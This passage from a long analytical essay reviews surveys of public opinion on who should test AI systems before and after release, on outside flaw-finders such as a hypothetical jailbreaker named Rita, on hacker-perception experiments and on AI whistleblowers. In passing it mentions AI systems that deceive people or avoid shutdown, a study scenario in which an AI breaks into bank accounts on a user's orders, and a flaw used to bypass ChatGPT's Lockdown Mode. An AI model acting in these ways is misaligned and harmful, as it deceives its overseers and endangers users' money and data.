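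The most direct evidence on who people want to do the testing comes from a survey Gallup ran in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Gallup asked who should conduct safety tests and evaluations of AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% said independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company.

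Those figures add up to 157%, so respondents could name more than one tester. At least 20% must have named both independent experts and the government. Many people therefore want several parties to test the same system, much as Longpre recommends.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper in favor of outside audits of the leading AI companies, cites recent polling as a sign that Americans prefer independent expert evaluation to both self-assessment and direct government testing. Gallup's results are consistent with that, but they are weaker evidence of a preference than they look, because respondents could name more than one tester. Those who named both experts and the government expressed no preference between them, so Gallup's percentages don't show how many people would choose experts if they could pick only one.

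The phrase "independent experts" also leaves open who hires the experts. Some of Gallup's respondents may have pictured an auditing firm hired by the developer, and others a university laboratory that takes no money from anyone. Some people might change their minds if they learned that the company pays the experts, particularly the 43% in Verasight's survey who suspect the industry's motives, but none of these polls tested that.

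Gallup also asked who should create the rules for companies developing AI. Support was 54% for the government, 53% for companies working together on shared rules, and only 16% for each company writing its own. People seem to object less to the industry's involvement than to a company being the only judge of its own conduct.

The two organizations ran another survey in June 2026, with 3,152 adults. According to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), 68% called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, while trust in AI remained low and largely unchanged. The published highlights cover use, training and trust, so the 72% figure for independent experts predates the argument over Fable 5.

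Other surveys suggest that people trust independent experts, but they did not cover testing. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) found that Americans in both parties trusted independent experts to create guardrails for AI, while trust in government and industry to regulate it had stalled. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, but one respondent in five trusted nobody.

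Academics and journalists are typical third parties, so this finding is probably the most encouraging in any of the polls for outsiders who test AI without a contract. But it doesn't show whether people approve of the testing itself. Someone could take a professor's advice about which chatbot to give a child and still be appalled to learn that the professor tries to get drug recipes out of it.

The institute also scored respondents on 16 questions about AI's current abilities. Among the 24% with the highest scores, university researchers were the most trusted, but 26% trusted no one. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted AI company executives and engineers about as much as researchers at universities and nonprofits. People who know more about AI thus seem to be more selective about whom they trust. However, the scores partly reflect the sponsor's own concerns, since respondents earned credit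 for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already worried about AI would have found those questions easier.

RAND, an American research organization, asked a question that seems similar to Gallup's and got a very different answer. It surveyed 2,000 adults through its American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and funded the survey with its own income and philanthropic gifts, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Respondents first rated how important it is for a responsible entity, "such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization", to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a scale up to 10, 78% gave at least a 6 and 48% gave a 10. The question did not distinguish between monitoring before and after release.

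RAND then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary and "none of the above". *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reported that more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who picked an institution, the two partnerships were the most popular.

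Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people with no opinion, and some of their results support this. They used a multinomial logit model, which estimates how the odds of choosing a given institution over "none of the above" vary with each respondent characteristic, holding the others constant. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose each institution. Respondents with household incomes of at least $100,000 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership as those with incomes under $25,000. "None of the above" was therefore more common among people who were less engaged with the subject or had less money.

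But some people may have chosen "none of the above" because the list left out those they trusted. It didn't include universities, independent experts or nonprofits, although RAND had used a nonprofit as an example of a responsible overseer in the earlier question. The 72% of Gallup's respondents who named independent experts could not have chosen them here. The question was also about managing and operating AI systems, and a person might trust nobody on the list to run a very powerful AI but still be glad to have several of them test it.

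In the model, people who want more monitoring of AI are also more likely to choose a multinational partnership and, to a lesser extent, the US government, and less likely to choose private firms. Each extra point on the monitoring scale is associated with 23% higher odds for a multinational partnership (coefficient 0.208), about 12% higher odds for the US government (0.111), and about 9% lower odds for private firms (−0.097). The coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, so raising e to each one gives the change in odds (e^0.208 ≈ 1.23, or 23% higher).

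Many people are unsure who should be in charge, even when the choices are familiar. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its national panel whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Yet in the same survey, only about 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent said too little, and that share reached 68% by the summer. These questions are about regulation in general, but the pattern is the same as with testing, in that most people want more of it and many are unsure who should be responsible.

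### How trust has changed since 2018

Americans were unsure whom to trust with AI long before ChatGPT. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults through YouGov about their confidence in various institutions to develop AI or manage it in the public interest. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports that 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, the highest share for any institution, compared with 49% for the US military and 44% for technology companies.

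The survey asked each respondent to rate five of fifteen institutions, chosen at random. About 670 people therefore rated each institution, and the margin of error is around 4 points or somewhat more. The researchers' one-point lead over the military is too small to be meaningful given that margin. The more notable finding is that even the most trusted institution was trusted by no more than half of the people who rated it.

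In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 41% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI, and 26% had that much confidence in the federal government. Eight years later, 49% of Verasight's respondents would give the government the final say in a safety dispute, and 15% would give it to the companies. Zhang and Dafoe asked people to rate each institution separately, while Verasight made them choose, so a person with little confidence in either could still choose the government. But the companies' 15-point lead became a 34-point lead for the government, and the difference in wording seems unlikely to explain the whole change.

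Companies do badly in recent polls, but naming them appears to have made little difference in Verasight's survey, where Anthropic got 14% and "AI companies" got 15%. Zhang and Dafoe, however, found that people trusted individual technology firms less than "tech companies" in general. More than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook, which was then in the middle of a scandal over users' data.

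University researchers ranked near the top for public trust in both Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. That consistency matters because the two surveys had different sponsors and methods. But the 2018 question was about developing AI and the 2025 question was about giving advice on safety. Neither was about finding flaws in someone else's product. The trust may also not extend to Rita, a translator with no university affiliation.

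### Evidence from other countries

There is very little direct evidence from outside the United States. Ready Research's database has questions on mandatory safety testing from only two countries. Most of the international surveys measure trust in AI or in regulators, which is at best weak evidence of how people would feel about outside testing.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles surveys from more than 30 countries. People in Southeast Asia are consistently the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more skeptical. If Gallup asked people in Singapore or Indonesia its question about testers, the government might do better than the 48% it got from Americans, but that is a guess, since these surveys asked about regulation rather than testing.

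Australians, too, want oversight of AI, but few have heard of the bodies that might provide it. The Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organization, polled the public in February 2026 as part of its campaign for safer AI. Its *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that only 9% of Australians had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. After reading some basic information about these initiatives, most thought they could be effective. When respondents had to choose between strict and minimal rules, with no balanced option, 69% chose strict.

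For *The UK AI Compass*, Stone (2026) surveyed 2,911 adults in Britain and ran five focus groups on what people want from AI regulation. Stone criticizes discussions of public opinion on AI for still crudely sorting people into excited or afraid, for or against. Views on testing can't be inferred from these categories, since an enthusiast may want outside tests as much as a pessimist does. Zhang and Dafoe compared their survey of Americans with a 2017 Eurobarometer and found Europeans and Americans about equally likely to say that AI and robots need careful management (82% of Americans did). This suggests that the two publics started with similar views, but the comparison doesn't show whom Europeans would want as testers now.

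### What experts say about the same practices

Researchers have asked experts more specific questions than pollsters have asked the public. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices for leading AI developers, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% at least somewhat agreed that developers should commission third-party audits of their models, and the same share agreed on red-teaming. Verasight's question on independent review also concerned outside examination before deployment, but Verasight asked the public what the law should require, while the experts judged what companies should do. The experts' list also included bug bounties and giving independent researchers access to released models, and respondents on average agreed with all 50 practices. In *Effective Mitigations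 for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts how effective and feasible 27 measures would be. The three best-rated were third-party audits before deployment, risk assessments before deployment, and a measure that combined incident reports with sharing security information. Few members of the public could judge whether such measures work, and the 51 and 76 experts chosen for these surveys don't represent even their own profession. Experts and the public both seem to want audits, but their views on bug bounties can't be compared because only the experts were asked about them.

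## Whether support holds when costs and objections are stated

In Verasight's survey, 89% of respondents supported independent review of AI, but they did not have to accept slower products, higher prices or more power for the federal government in return, any of which a real law might bring. Someone who would drop the idea if it meant any delay could give the same answer as someone who would wait years for a safer chatbot. The answers show which way people lean, but are weak evidence of what they would choose if testing meant giving up something else they want.

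People can also hold a view without giving it much priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). If most people who think extinction is likely don't treat AI as a priority, most people who favor independent review probably don't either.

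Polls can also overstate how well a popular proposal would do in a vote. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling — but there's a catch*, describes research that compared state ballot measure results since 1958 with polling estimates of support. The polls tended to overstate support for popular measures and understate it for unpopular ones. Morris calls this a bias toward the status quo, but adds that voters differ from the adults whom pollsters interview, which could explain part of the gap.

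A *conjoint experiment* adds a constraint by making respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran one with 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States. Each package of AI rules aimed at either safety or innovation, put either the government or technology firms in charge, and was either national or international. On average, respondents in all seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation, but safety packages were chosen over innovation packages by only 12 points, or about 56% to 44%.

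Those figures understate the preference for safety, because both packages in a pair could have the same aim. If the researchers drew the aims independently, half the pairs had matching aims, and respondents chose the safety package in about 62% of the rest. That is still a much smaller majority than the polls on testing suggest. The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and none of the features was about testing.

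Three American surveys presented costs or objections alongside questions about testing or verification. The AI Policy Institute wrote objections into its questions, the nonprofit Fathom asked what people would give up, and the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had respondents read arguments on both sides.

### Testing with an objection attached

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute told likely voters that federal experts were testing advanced models for national security risks before release. Respondents read that supporters wanted to catch serious risks before the models were widely available, and that critics feared too much government influence over companies and slower AI development. Support for the testing was 59%, 30 points below Verasight's figure for independent review.

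The objection can't explain all of that gap. Verasight asked about independent evaluators and offered no "not sure" option, whereas 18% of the institute's respondents were unsure about government testing. The institute's question about a formal review before release is closer to Verasight's, and 65% supported the review even though they read that it could create red tape and slow innovation. Among those who gave an opinion, 77% were in favor, which narrows the gap with Verasight to 12 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from dislike of the government rather than the objection.

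| AI Policy Institute question | Objection or alternative | For | Against, or chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal experts test models before release | Government influence, slower development | 59% | 23% | 18% |
| Formal review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Law requiring companies to test before release | Slower innovation, government control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
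| Required federal review before release | Voluntary federal review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Formal review before release, as for new drugs | Companies test their own models, and the government acts mainly after problems occur | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Government sets and checks safety standards | Companies set and check their own | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Protection for AI company employees who report safety problems | Legal disputes, leaks of company secrets | 69% | 14% | 17% |

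In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the pollsters write that they paired each option with its strongest objection, but they did so inconsistently. Respondents who chose between required and voluntary review read a definition of each but no argument against either, so the 65% support for required review is not evidence that support survives an objection.

The institute also reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, and concludes that support holds up however the question is asked. But the eight questions were about different proposals. The 59% is for testing by federal experts, while the 78% is for mandatory safety and security standards, with no mention of testing. The 19-point range therefore reflects both the wording and the popularity of the proposals. A pollster could separate the two by showing half the respondents a proposal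 with its objection and the other half the same proposal without it, but the published results include no such comparison.

Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's, but 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safeguards. Support for a ban on local data centers fell less sharply, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from unregulated data centers to ones with AI safeguards. Majority support for testing before release could also shrink if the alternative were something people liked better than trusting the companies.

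The report's presentation leans toward regulation, although the report sets out no policy position and the institute describes its work as independent research and polling. The title refers to a "safety majority", and an earlier release, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, stated that voters "overwhelmingly favor proactive federal oversight".

### What people would give up

Fathom, which works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online from January 29 to February 4, 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated the importance of twenty principles for a good future with AI. They then rated the principles again with costs stated, and chose between principles that could conflict.

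Mentioning drawbacks made little difference. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 86% of respondents still considered verification important "even if it slows innovation", and 87% still considered accountability important even if it exposed companies to legal liability. These ratings are a weak test of support because respondents could call everything important. They had also just rated the same principles without the drawbacks and may have wanted to seem consistent. In addition, people who don't work for an AI company may not see its legal liability as a drawback.

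Support was weaker when respondents had to choose. Although 83% had supported slowing the development of very advanced AI until people understand its risks better, only 49% preferred international coordination on it, while 41% preferred full American control. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it meant the United States would give up some control.

According to Axios, 90% considered it important that someone verify AI products for children as safe before use. But the public was split when Fathom asked people to choose between verifying these products before launch and deploying them faster with ongoing monitoring. Fathom's summary gives no percentages for this question, but many people who had called verification before use important must have been willing to let a product out first if someone kept monitoring it. The summary doesn't specify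 who would do the monitoring.

Fathom has its own policy to promote. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market of licensed organizations that would verify AI systems for companies that opt in. Fathom publicized the survey while state lawmakers were considering bills on independent verification, as its *New Poll* mentions. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which takes no corporate money, so its interest seems to be in the policy rather than profit. It also published the results on American control, which make its case for governance harder to argue.

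### Opinion after hearing both sides

In February 2024, more than a year before the 2025 survey, the Program for Public Consultation presented 3,610 registered voters with its proposals for testing AI systems before use and auditing them afterward (*Survey on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Favor tests before use | 81% | 79% |
| Republicans | 76% | 84% |
| Democrats | 88% | 81% |
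| Independents | 71% | 63% |
| Favor audits of programs in use | 77% | 78% |
| Republicans | 74% | 82% |
| Democrats | 82% | 78% |
| Independents | 73% | 65% |
| Found each argument for tests convincing | 81–87% | 77–84% |
| Found each argument against tests convincing | 49–66% | 59–69% |

More people found each of the five arguments against testing before use convincing in 2025 than in 2024. The share convinced that the market would solve the problem, for example, rose from 49% to 59%. Support for the tests fell by only about two points. The two samples came from different panels, and one was limited to registered voters, so the rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind. But the results suggest that people can find objections to testing convincing and still support it.

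The 2025 answers were similar. The objection that the most people found convincing, at 69%, was that federal officials could write their own biases into the tests. The argument that companies cut corners on safety to beat their competitors was convincing to 84%, so at least 53% must have found both convincing. More people found the argument about cutting corners *very* convincing (40%, against 25% for the objection about bias), which may be why most of them decided in favor.

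This is the best evidence that support for testing survives criticism, because respondents had to consider five arguments against it. But the Program for Public Consultation didn't ask for their opinion of the proposal beforehand, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds in either direction. Respondents also had only two options at the end. They read about costs such as higher prices but weren't told the amounts, and it is easier to agree that testing "would cost money" than to agree to pay $5 more a month for a chatbot.

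Democrats were more favorable than Republicans to both proposals in the survey taken under President Biden, but Republicans were more favorable in the one taken under President Trump. The AI Policy Institute's poll also found more support for testing by federal experts among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%). Some people seem to judge government testing partly by who runs the government.

### From testing to reporting

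Support for independent testing does not by itself show that people want outsiders to look for flaws in released systems and report them. They would also have to mean third parties by "independent," have reasons that still apply after release, and accept both probing that no company invited and reports that outsiders publish. There is decent evidence that people want checks after release, but much less that they would accept uninvited probing.

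The same people would also have to meet all three conditions, so majority agreement with each part of the argument would not guarantee majority agreement with its conclusion. Suppose each condition holds for 70% of those who support independent testing. If the conditions are unrelated, all three hold for about 34% of supporters (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In the worst case, all three hold for only 10%.

### Whether "independent" means a third party

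A tester who has no contract and answers to neither the developer nor the government would suit people who distrust both. In a 2026 Pew survey reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. In Fathom's survey, 71% trusted independent experts to provide safeguards, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials.

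"Independent" may suggest a professional with official approval more than someone without a contract with the AI company. Fathom uses the word for licensed verifiers who work with companies that opt in, which would make them second parties. In the Maryland surveys, the tester could be the government or an "independent third-party verified by the government", but the Program for Public Consultation (2024) described the tests in its report as "government-run", omitting the third party. Respondents are unlikely to distinguish between these terms if researchers use them so loosely.

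Some people may not need the tester to be an outsider. The AI Policy Institute found that 71% supported a law requiring companies to test their own models, 12 points more than supported testing by federal experts. The proposals also differ in that the law would be binding, while the federal testing relied on agreements with companies. But the result is consistent with many people mainly wanting someone to make sure that testing happens.

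None of these pollsters asked respondents which testers they had in mind. The options could have included a contracted auditing firm, a government laboratory, a professor with no ties to the company and a customer like Rita.

### Whether the reasons outlast release

The Maryland surveys provide the most direct evidence here because they asked the same people about tests before use and audits afterward. In 2025, 79% favored the tests and 78% favored the audits, so at least 57% favored both. Most people therefore didn't think a test before use made later checks unnecessary. Before answering, they read two points that apply to chatbots: some programs already in use had never had such a test, and programs can change as they learn or as companies update them.

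Respondents also considered the argument that companies should have to disclose how they trained their programs because tests and audits can't examine every possible output, and 78% found it convincing. The same reasoning supports letting many people look for flaws after release.

Many people's worries about AI come from products already on the market. In a British survey, two-thirds of the public said they had encountered harm from AI, most often false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) or deepfakes (58%), according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. In a survey of Americans that Anthropic published, 47% ranked legal liability for harm, which applies only after a product has hurt someone, among the best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity.

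But some reasons for testing apply only before release. The supporters in the AI Policy Institute's questions wanted to catch dangers before a model became widely available. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a Maryland respondent who wanted programs to work as well as possible beforehand, instead of "reacting based on flaws". If Rita told this person about her jailbreak, they might say the company should never have released the chatbot. They could want the company to withdraw it and see no point in inviting more people to look for flaws.

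The 68% who preferred formal review to relying on the companies may also have wanted checks after launch. The split among Fathom's respondents over products for children suggests that many people would accept monitoring in place of verification before launch if they couldn't have both.

The Maryland audits also differ from Rita's case, because an official who checks lending software has legal authority and a defined task, and Rita has neither. Support for the audits therefore doesn't show whether people want members of the public to look for flaws too.

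### Whether people would accept uninvited probing

The closest evidence is an AI Policy Institute survey question about a bill to protect AI company workers who report safety risks or violations of the law to the government. Respondents read that the bill could let employees leak company secrets "under the guise of safety concerns", but 69% still supported it and 14% opposed it. Support was almost the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

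The Maryland survey found a similar pattern for disclosure of training information. The objection that disclosure could lead to leaks and compromise intellectual property convinced 59% of respondents. Another 2025 argument, that disclosure on demand is like a search of private property and should require a judge's approval, convinced 66%. In the end, 74% favored requiring companies to give the government the information on request, only five points fewer than favored tests before use.

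Both cases differ from Rita's in ways that could matter to people. An employee already has permission to work with the system, and the bill protects reports to the government. The Maryland proposal would also send the information to the government. Rita, however, needs to try things that the company may have forbidden, and she may publish what she finds. Many people who worried about an official searching a company's property might object more to a stranger doing so without asking.

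Publishing a flaw could also let criminals use a jailbreak before the company fixes it, a risk these surveys didn't mention. The objections in the surveys were mostly about slower innovation, legal disputes and government power. The 89% support Verasight found for publishing safety test results doesn't show whether people would accept this risk, since a company can report that its model failed a test without explaining how to reproduce the failure. Support that holds up against the surveys' objections might still fall if respondents were warned about criminals.

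A pollster could separate these issues by asking individually whether an outsider should be allowed to try, without permission, to make a chatbot misbehave, to report a flaw privately, to publish it after a fix, or to publish it if the company never answers. People might well approve of private reporting and disapprove of testing without permission, even though Rita can't confirm a jailbreak without trying it again.

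## How people judge someone who finds a flaw uninvited

No survey or experiment appears to have measured what the public thinks of a person who finds a flaw in an AI system uninvited. The closest evidence is about computer hackers and doesn't involve AI. It is also old: a set of experiments that began in 2013, a commercial survey from 2016, and two experiments reported in 2020. All of it concerns websites and networks already in use, so it resembles flaw reporting after release more than testing before release.

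Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have studied a related question, whom people blame when an AI system does harm. In one story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a malicious user tells an AI to make money by breaking into accounts at a bank, and it does. The developer had learned from pre-release tests that the AI could suggest such attacks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Readers can blame the user, the developer or the AI, but no outsider in the story finds the flaw and tries to warn anyone.

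### Tom Smith and the customer records

The most detailed evidence on hackers is in *Perception Versus Punishment in Cybercrime* (Graves, Acquisti and Anderson, 2019), which reports two studies with more than 2,600 respondents in the United States. To find out whether sentences under the main federal law against hacking matched public opinion, Graves and colleagues wrote stories about a crime and recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

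The first study consisted of six experiments in late 2013. In the basic story, a man named Tom Smith finds a security flaw in an insurance company's website while browsing the internet. He uses the flaw to enter the company's internal network and download 100,000 customer records. He doesn't use or release the records, and the customers suffer no harm. Each experiment varied one detail at random. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how wrongful, harmful and serious Tom's actions were and how harshly the law should punish him.

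In the experiment on motive, 361 people read that Tom wanted to make money, that he was a student learning about computer security, or that he was an activist looking for evidence of corporate corruption. Graves and colleagues used an ordered probit model, which treats the seven possible answers as steps on a continuous scale. On that scale, people judged the student's actions 0.88 standard deviations less wrongful than the profiteer's, and the activist's 0.80 less. They also judged the student's and activist's actions less serious (by 0.60 and 0.54) and wanted milder punishments in both cases. They wanted to punish the activist somewhat more than the student, but otherwise judged the two about the same.

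Respondents seem to have objected to the greedy motive itself, rather than to any extra damage they expected from a greedy hacker. Their ratings of the potential harm did not differ significantly between the three motives. *Experimental Measurement of Attitudes Regarding Cybercrime* (2014), an earlier paper on the same experiments, explains that the researchers had worried about such a difference because respondents might assume that a hacker who wanted money would sell the data.

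The other experiments had more mixed results:

- **Type of data.** Of those who read that Tom took medical records, 72% rated the data 6 or 7 for sensitivity, compared with 34% of those who read that he took names, phone numbers and addresses. They did not consider his crime significantly more serious.
- **Scale.** The more records Tom took, from 10 to 1,000,000, the more wrongful, harmful and serious people found his actions.
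- **Losses.** A loss of $5 million made his actions seem more harmful than a cost of $1,000, and people wanted a harsher punishment, but they did not judge him significantly more wrongful. It made little difference whether the company or its customers lost the money.
- **The company's own carelessness.** When the company had failed to patch its servers, people held it more responsible, but they did not judge Tom any less harshly.
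- **Target.** Whether Tom took the data from a bank, a non-profit or a government agency had no significant effect on how wrongful or harmful people found it, or on the punishment they wanted.

The fourth result suggests that a company's carelessness does not excuse outside finders in the public's view. Respondents seem to have judged the company's fault and the intruder's fault separately.

In the second study, 223 people each rated 25 versions of a similar story, in which motive, data, scale, losses and target varied at random. Tom was now a programmer who looked for security flaws. In every version he downloaded records, published details of the flaw anonymously, and received a sentence that also varied. Respondents marked on a slider whether the sentence was too low or too high. The researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale, on which a higher number means that the respondent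 thought Tom deserved a harsher punishment.

| Change in the story | Effect on the rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Tom wanted money, rather than to learn about security | +10.4 |
| Tom wanted money, rather than evidence of corruption | +10.6 |
| Full identity details with Social Security numbers, rather than e-mail addresses | +11.7 |
| Health records, rather than e-mail addresses | +11.1 |
| Names, phone numbers and addresses, rather than e-mail addresses | +6.2 |
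| 100,000 records, rather than 10 | +5.4 |
| The organization lost $10 million, rather than $1,000 | +5.9 |
| Each customer lost $500, rather than $10 | +2.6 |
| The target was a bank, rather than a non-profit | +1.6 |
| The target was a bank, rather than a government agency | +1.2 (not significant) |

The study's main regression uses logarithms to estimate the effects of scale and losses, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. For example, ten times as many records added about 1.3 points.

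Changing Tom's motive from curiosity to greed shifted the ratings by ten points, as much as multiplying his prison term by about 3.3. On average, respondents who thought three months was right if Tom acted out of curiosity would have thought ten months was right if he acted out of greed.

Graves and colleagues call motive the most important factor. The largest gap between two types of data was slightly bigger than the gap for motive, but it compares the extremes of six categories, and the researchers noticed that the more sensitive types also had longer descriptions. Respondents may partly have been reacting to the length of the list. Data type also made no significant difference to seriousness ratings in the first study, in which each person read only one story. Motive mattered in both studies, so it is the safer finding. The first study is also closer to how people hear about hackers in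 the news, one case at a time.

The small difference between banks and non-profits is much less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded people who had failed an attention check.

Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When Graves and colleagues analyzed each respondent separately, some were much more lenient toward the activist than toward the profiteer, and others were harsher. Some of that spread is noise, because each person gave only 25 ratings.

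### What a crime story leaves out

Unlike a good-faith researcher, Tom entered a private network, copied strangers' personal data and never told the company. The researchers also referred to "the crime Tom Smith committed" in the first study and told respondents in the second that a court had convicted him. Respondents who thought he had done nothing wrong therefore had to disagree with the premise.

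These experiments are therefore good evidence of which details make people judge an intruder more harshly or leniently. A finder's motive probably matters in milder cases too. But the ratings are weak evidence of how many people would approve of someone who looks for flaws without permission and reports them privately.

The stories also never varied some of the details that matter most for flaw reporting. Tom never had permission, warned the company or waited for a fix. He published the flaw in every version of the second study, so nobody can calculate how much publishing it counted against him. He also never acted to protect the customers. The student who wants to learn about security comes closest, but he is mainly helping himself, and people might be more lenient toward someone who wanted to help others.

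A typical jailbreak doesn't expose anyone's records, which should make people more forgiving if the results on data apply to AI. But it can produce instructions for making drugs or weapons, a kind of danger that Tom's stories didn't include. Other AI flaws are closer to his case, such as the one researchers used to get around ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and reach a user's chat history, which could easily contain medical details.

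The respondents were also younger than the public as a whole, with a median age between 25 and 34, and Graves and colleagues caution against treating them as representative of Americans.

### What people assume about a hacker's motives

The researchers told respondents why Tom did it. In real life people often have to guess a finder's motive, and a December 2016 survey suggests that many guess unfavorably. The research firm Opinion Matters surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 16 and over for HackerOne, which sells bug bounty programs, and the security company Kaspersky Lab. According to SecurityWeek's *Survey Examines Cybersecurity Perception in U.S*, only 15% thought that hackers hack in order to report vulnerabilities, and 14% thought that hackers enjoy helping companies and governments understand their weaknesses.

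Among people aged 45 and over, 52% thought hackers had malicious motives, compared with 35% of those aged 16 to 24.

The survey deliberately did not distinguish between criminals and security researchers. Someone who admires researchers could still have thought of criminals on seeing the word "hacker", so the 15% is a poor estimate of how many people believe that a researcher means well. It is better evidence of how people react when a headline calls a finder a hacker without explaining the motive. Given how much motive mattered in Tom's case, that label could seriously harm a finder.

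Opinion Matters also asked about companies that use bug bounties and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to try to break into its systems. Only 22% of respondents said they would be more likely to buy from such a company, and 54% said it would make no difference. The remaining 24% must have given another answer, such as less likely or unsure. A higher figure would have benefited HackerOne, which makes the modest result more believable. The question was also about buying, and people can think bounties are a good idea without choosing where to buy on that basis.

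Newer surveys of this kind seem scarce. *Framing the Hacker* (2025), a German study, approximates public perception by analyzing how the media portray hackers.

### When the institution would not listen

People can also become more sympathetic to hackers when the target has treated them badly. *People are more positive about hacking* (Reynolds, 2020) describes two experiments by Maria Heering and colleagues at the University of Kent. In the first, 259 participants imagined getting an unfair mark on an important exam with vague questions, then complaining to the university. Half read that the university was unresponsive, and half that it was willing to address their complaints.

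All participants then read that hackers had left the message "learn to do your job" on the university's homepage. Those whom the university had ignored were angrier at it, and angrier participants considered the hacking more legitimate. Heering and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which a researcher on a survey website unfairly rejected the participants' work and the website either helped them or did not.

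The evidence is stronger for the first step in this chain. The researchers assigned the responses at random, so being ignored almost certainly caused the additional anger. They did not assign the anger itself, and people who anger easily may also be quicker to approve of hacking.

A defaced homepage is also very different from a flaw report, because it fixes nothing and is meant only to embarrass the university. If anger can make people more accepting of defacement, it might make them more accepting of someone who publishes a real flaw after the company has ignored her. But the participants imagined being wronged themselves, whereas most people who hear about Rita will never have written to the companies that didn't answer her.

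People may be more willing to excuse a hacker when the target heard a complaint and refused to act, as the university did, than when it was careless, as the insurance company was. This would reconcile these results with the finding that unpatched servers did not excuse Tom. If people do judge this way, a finder who warns the company first gains some protection in public opinion.

### Employees who leak safety concerns

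Pollsters have asked about employees who expose problems at their AI companies without permission. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 69% of 1,481 voters supported making it illegal for an AI company to retaliate against an employee who leaks information to the public suggesting that the company is compromising safety. Support was 75% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans. The poll ran from June 1 to 5, almost certainly in 2024, since the announcement gives no year but mentions the Senate's AI roadmap, which came out in May 2024.

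The AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports an August poll of 1,000 California voters on whistleblower protections in SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. In the poll, 69% preferred broad protections that covered contractors and any safety concern, and 17% preferred narrow ones for direct employees who report violations of the company's safety policy. The announcement omits the year, but it was probably 2024, because the Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) dates an earlier poll on the same bill to July 2024.

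The California question is closer to outside testing than the national one, because a contractor who tests a model is a second party. The national question, from 2024, was about leaks to the public, whereas the institute's 2026 question, which also drew 69% support, was about employees who report to the government. Many voters apparently accept that a safety concern may become public without the company's consent, though they might feel differently about a leak that contained a working jailbreak.

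Support for whistleblowers is high in other industries too. In a Marist poll described in Smulison's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 81% of likely voters wanted Congress to prioritize stronger protections for employees who report corporate fraud. The National Whistleblower Center, which published the article, campaigns for such laws.

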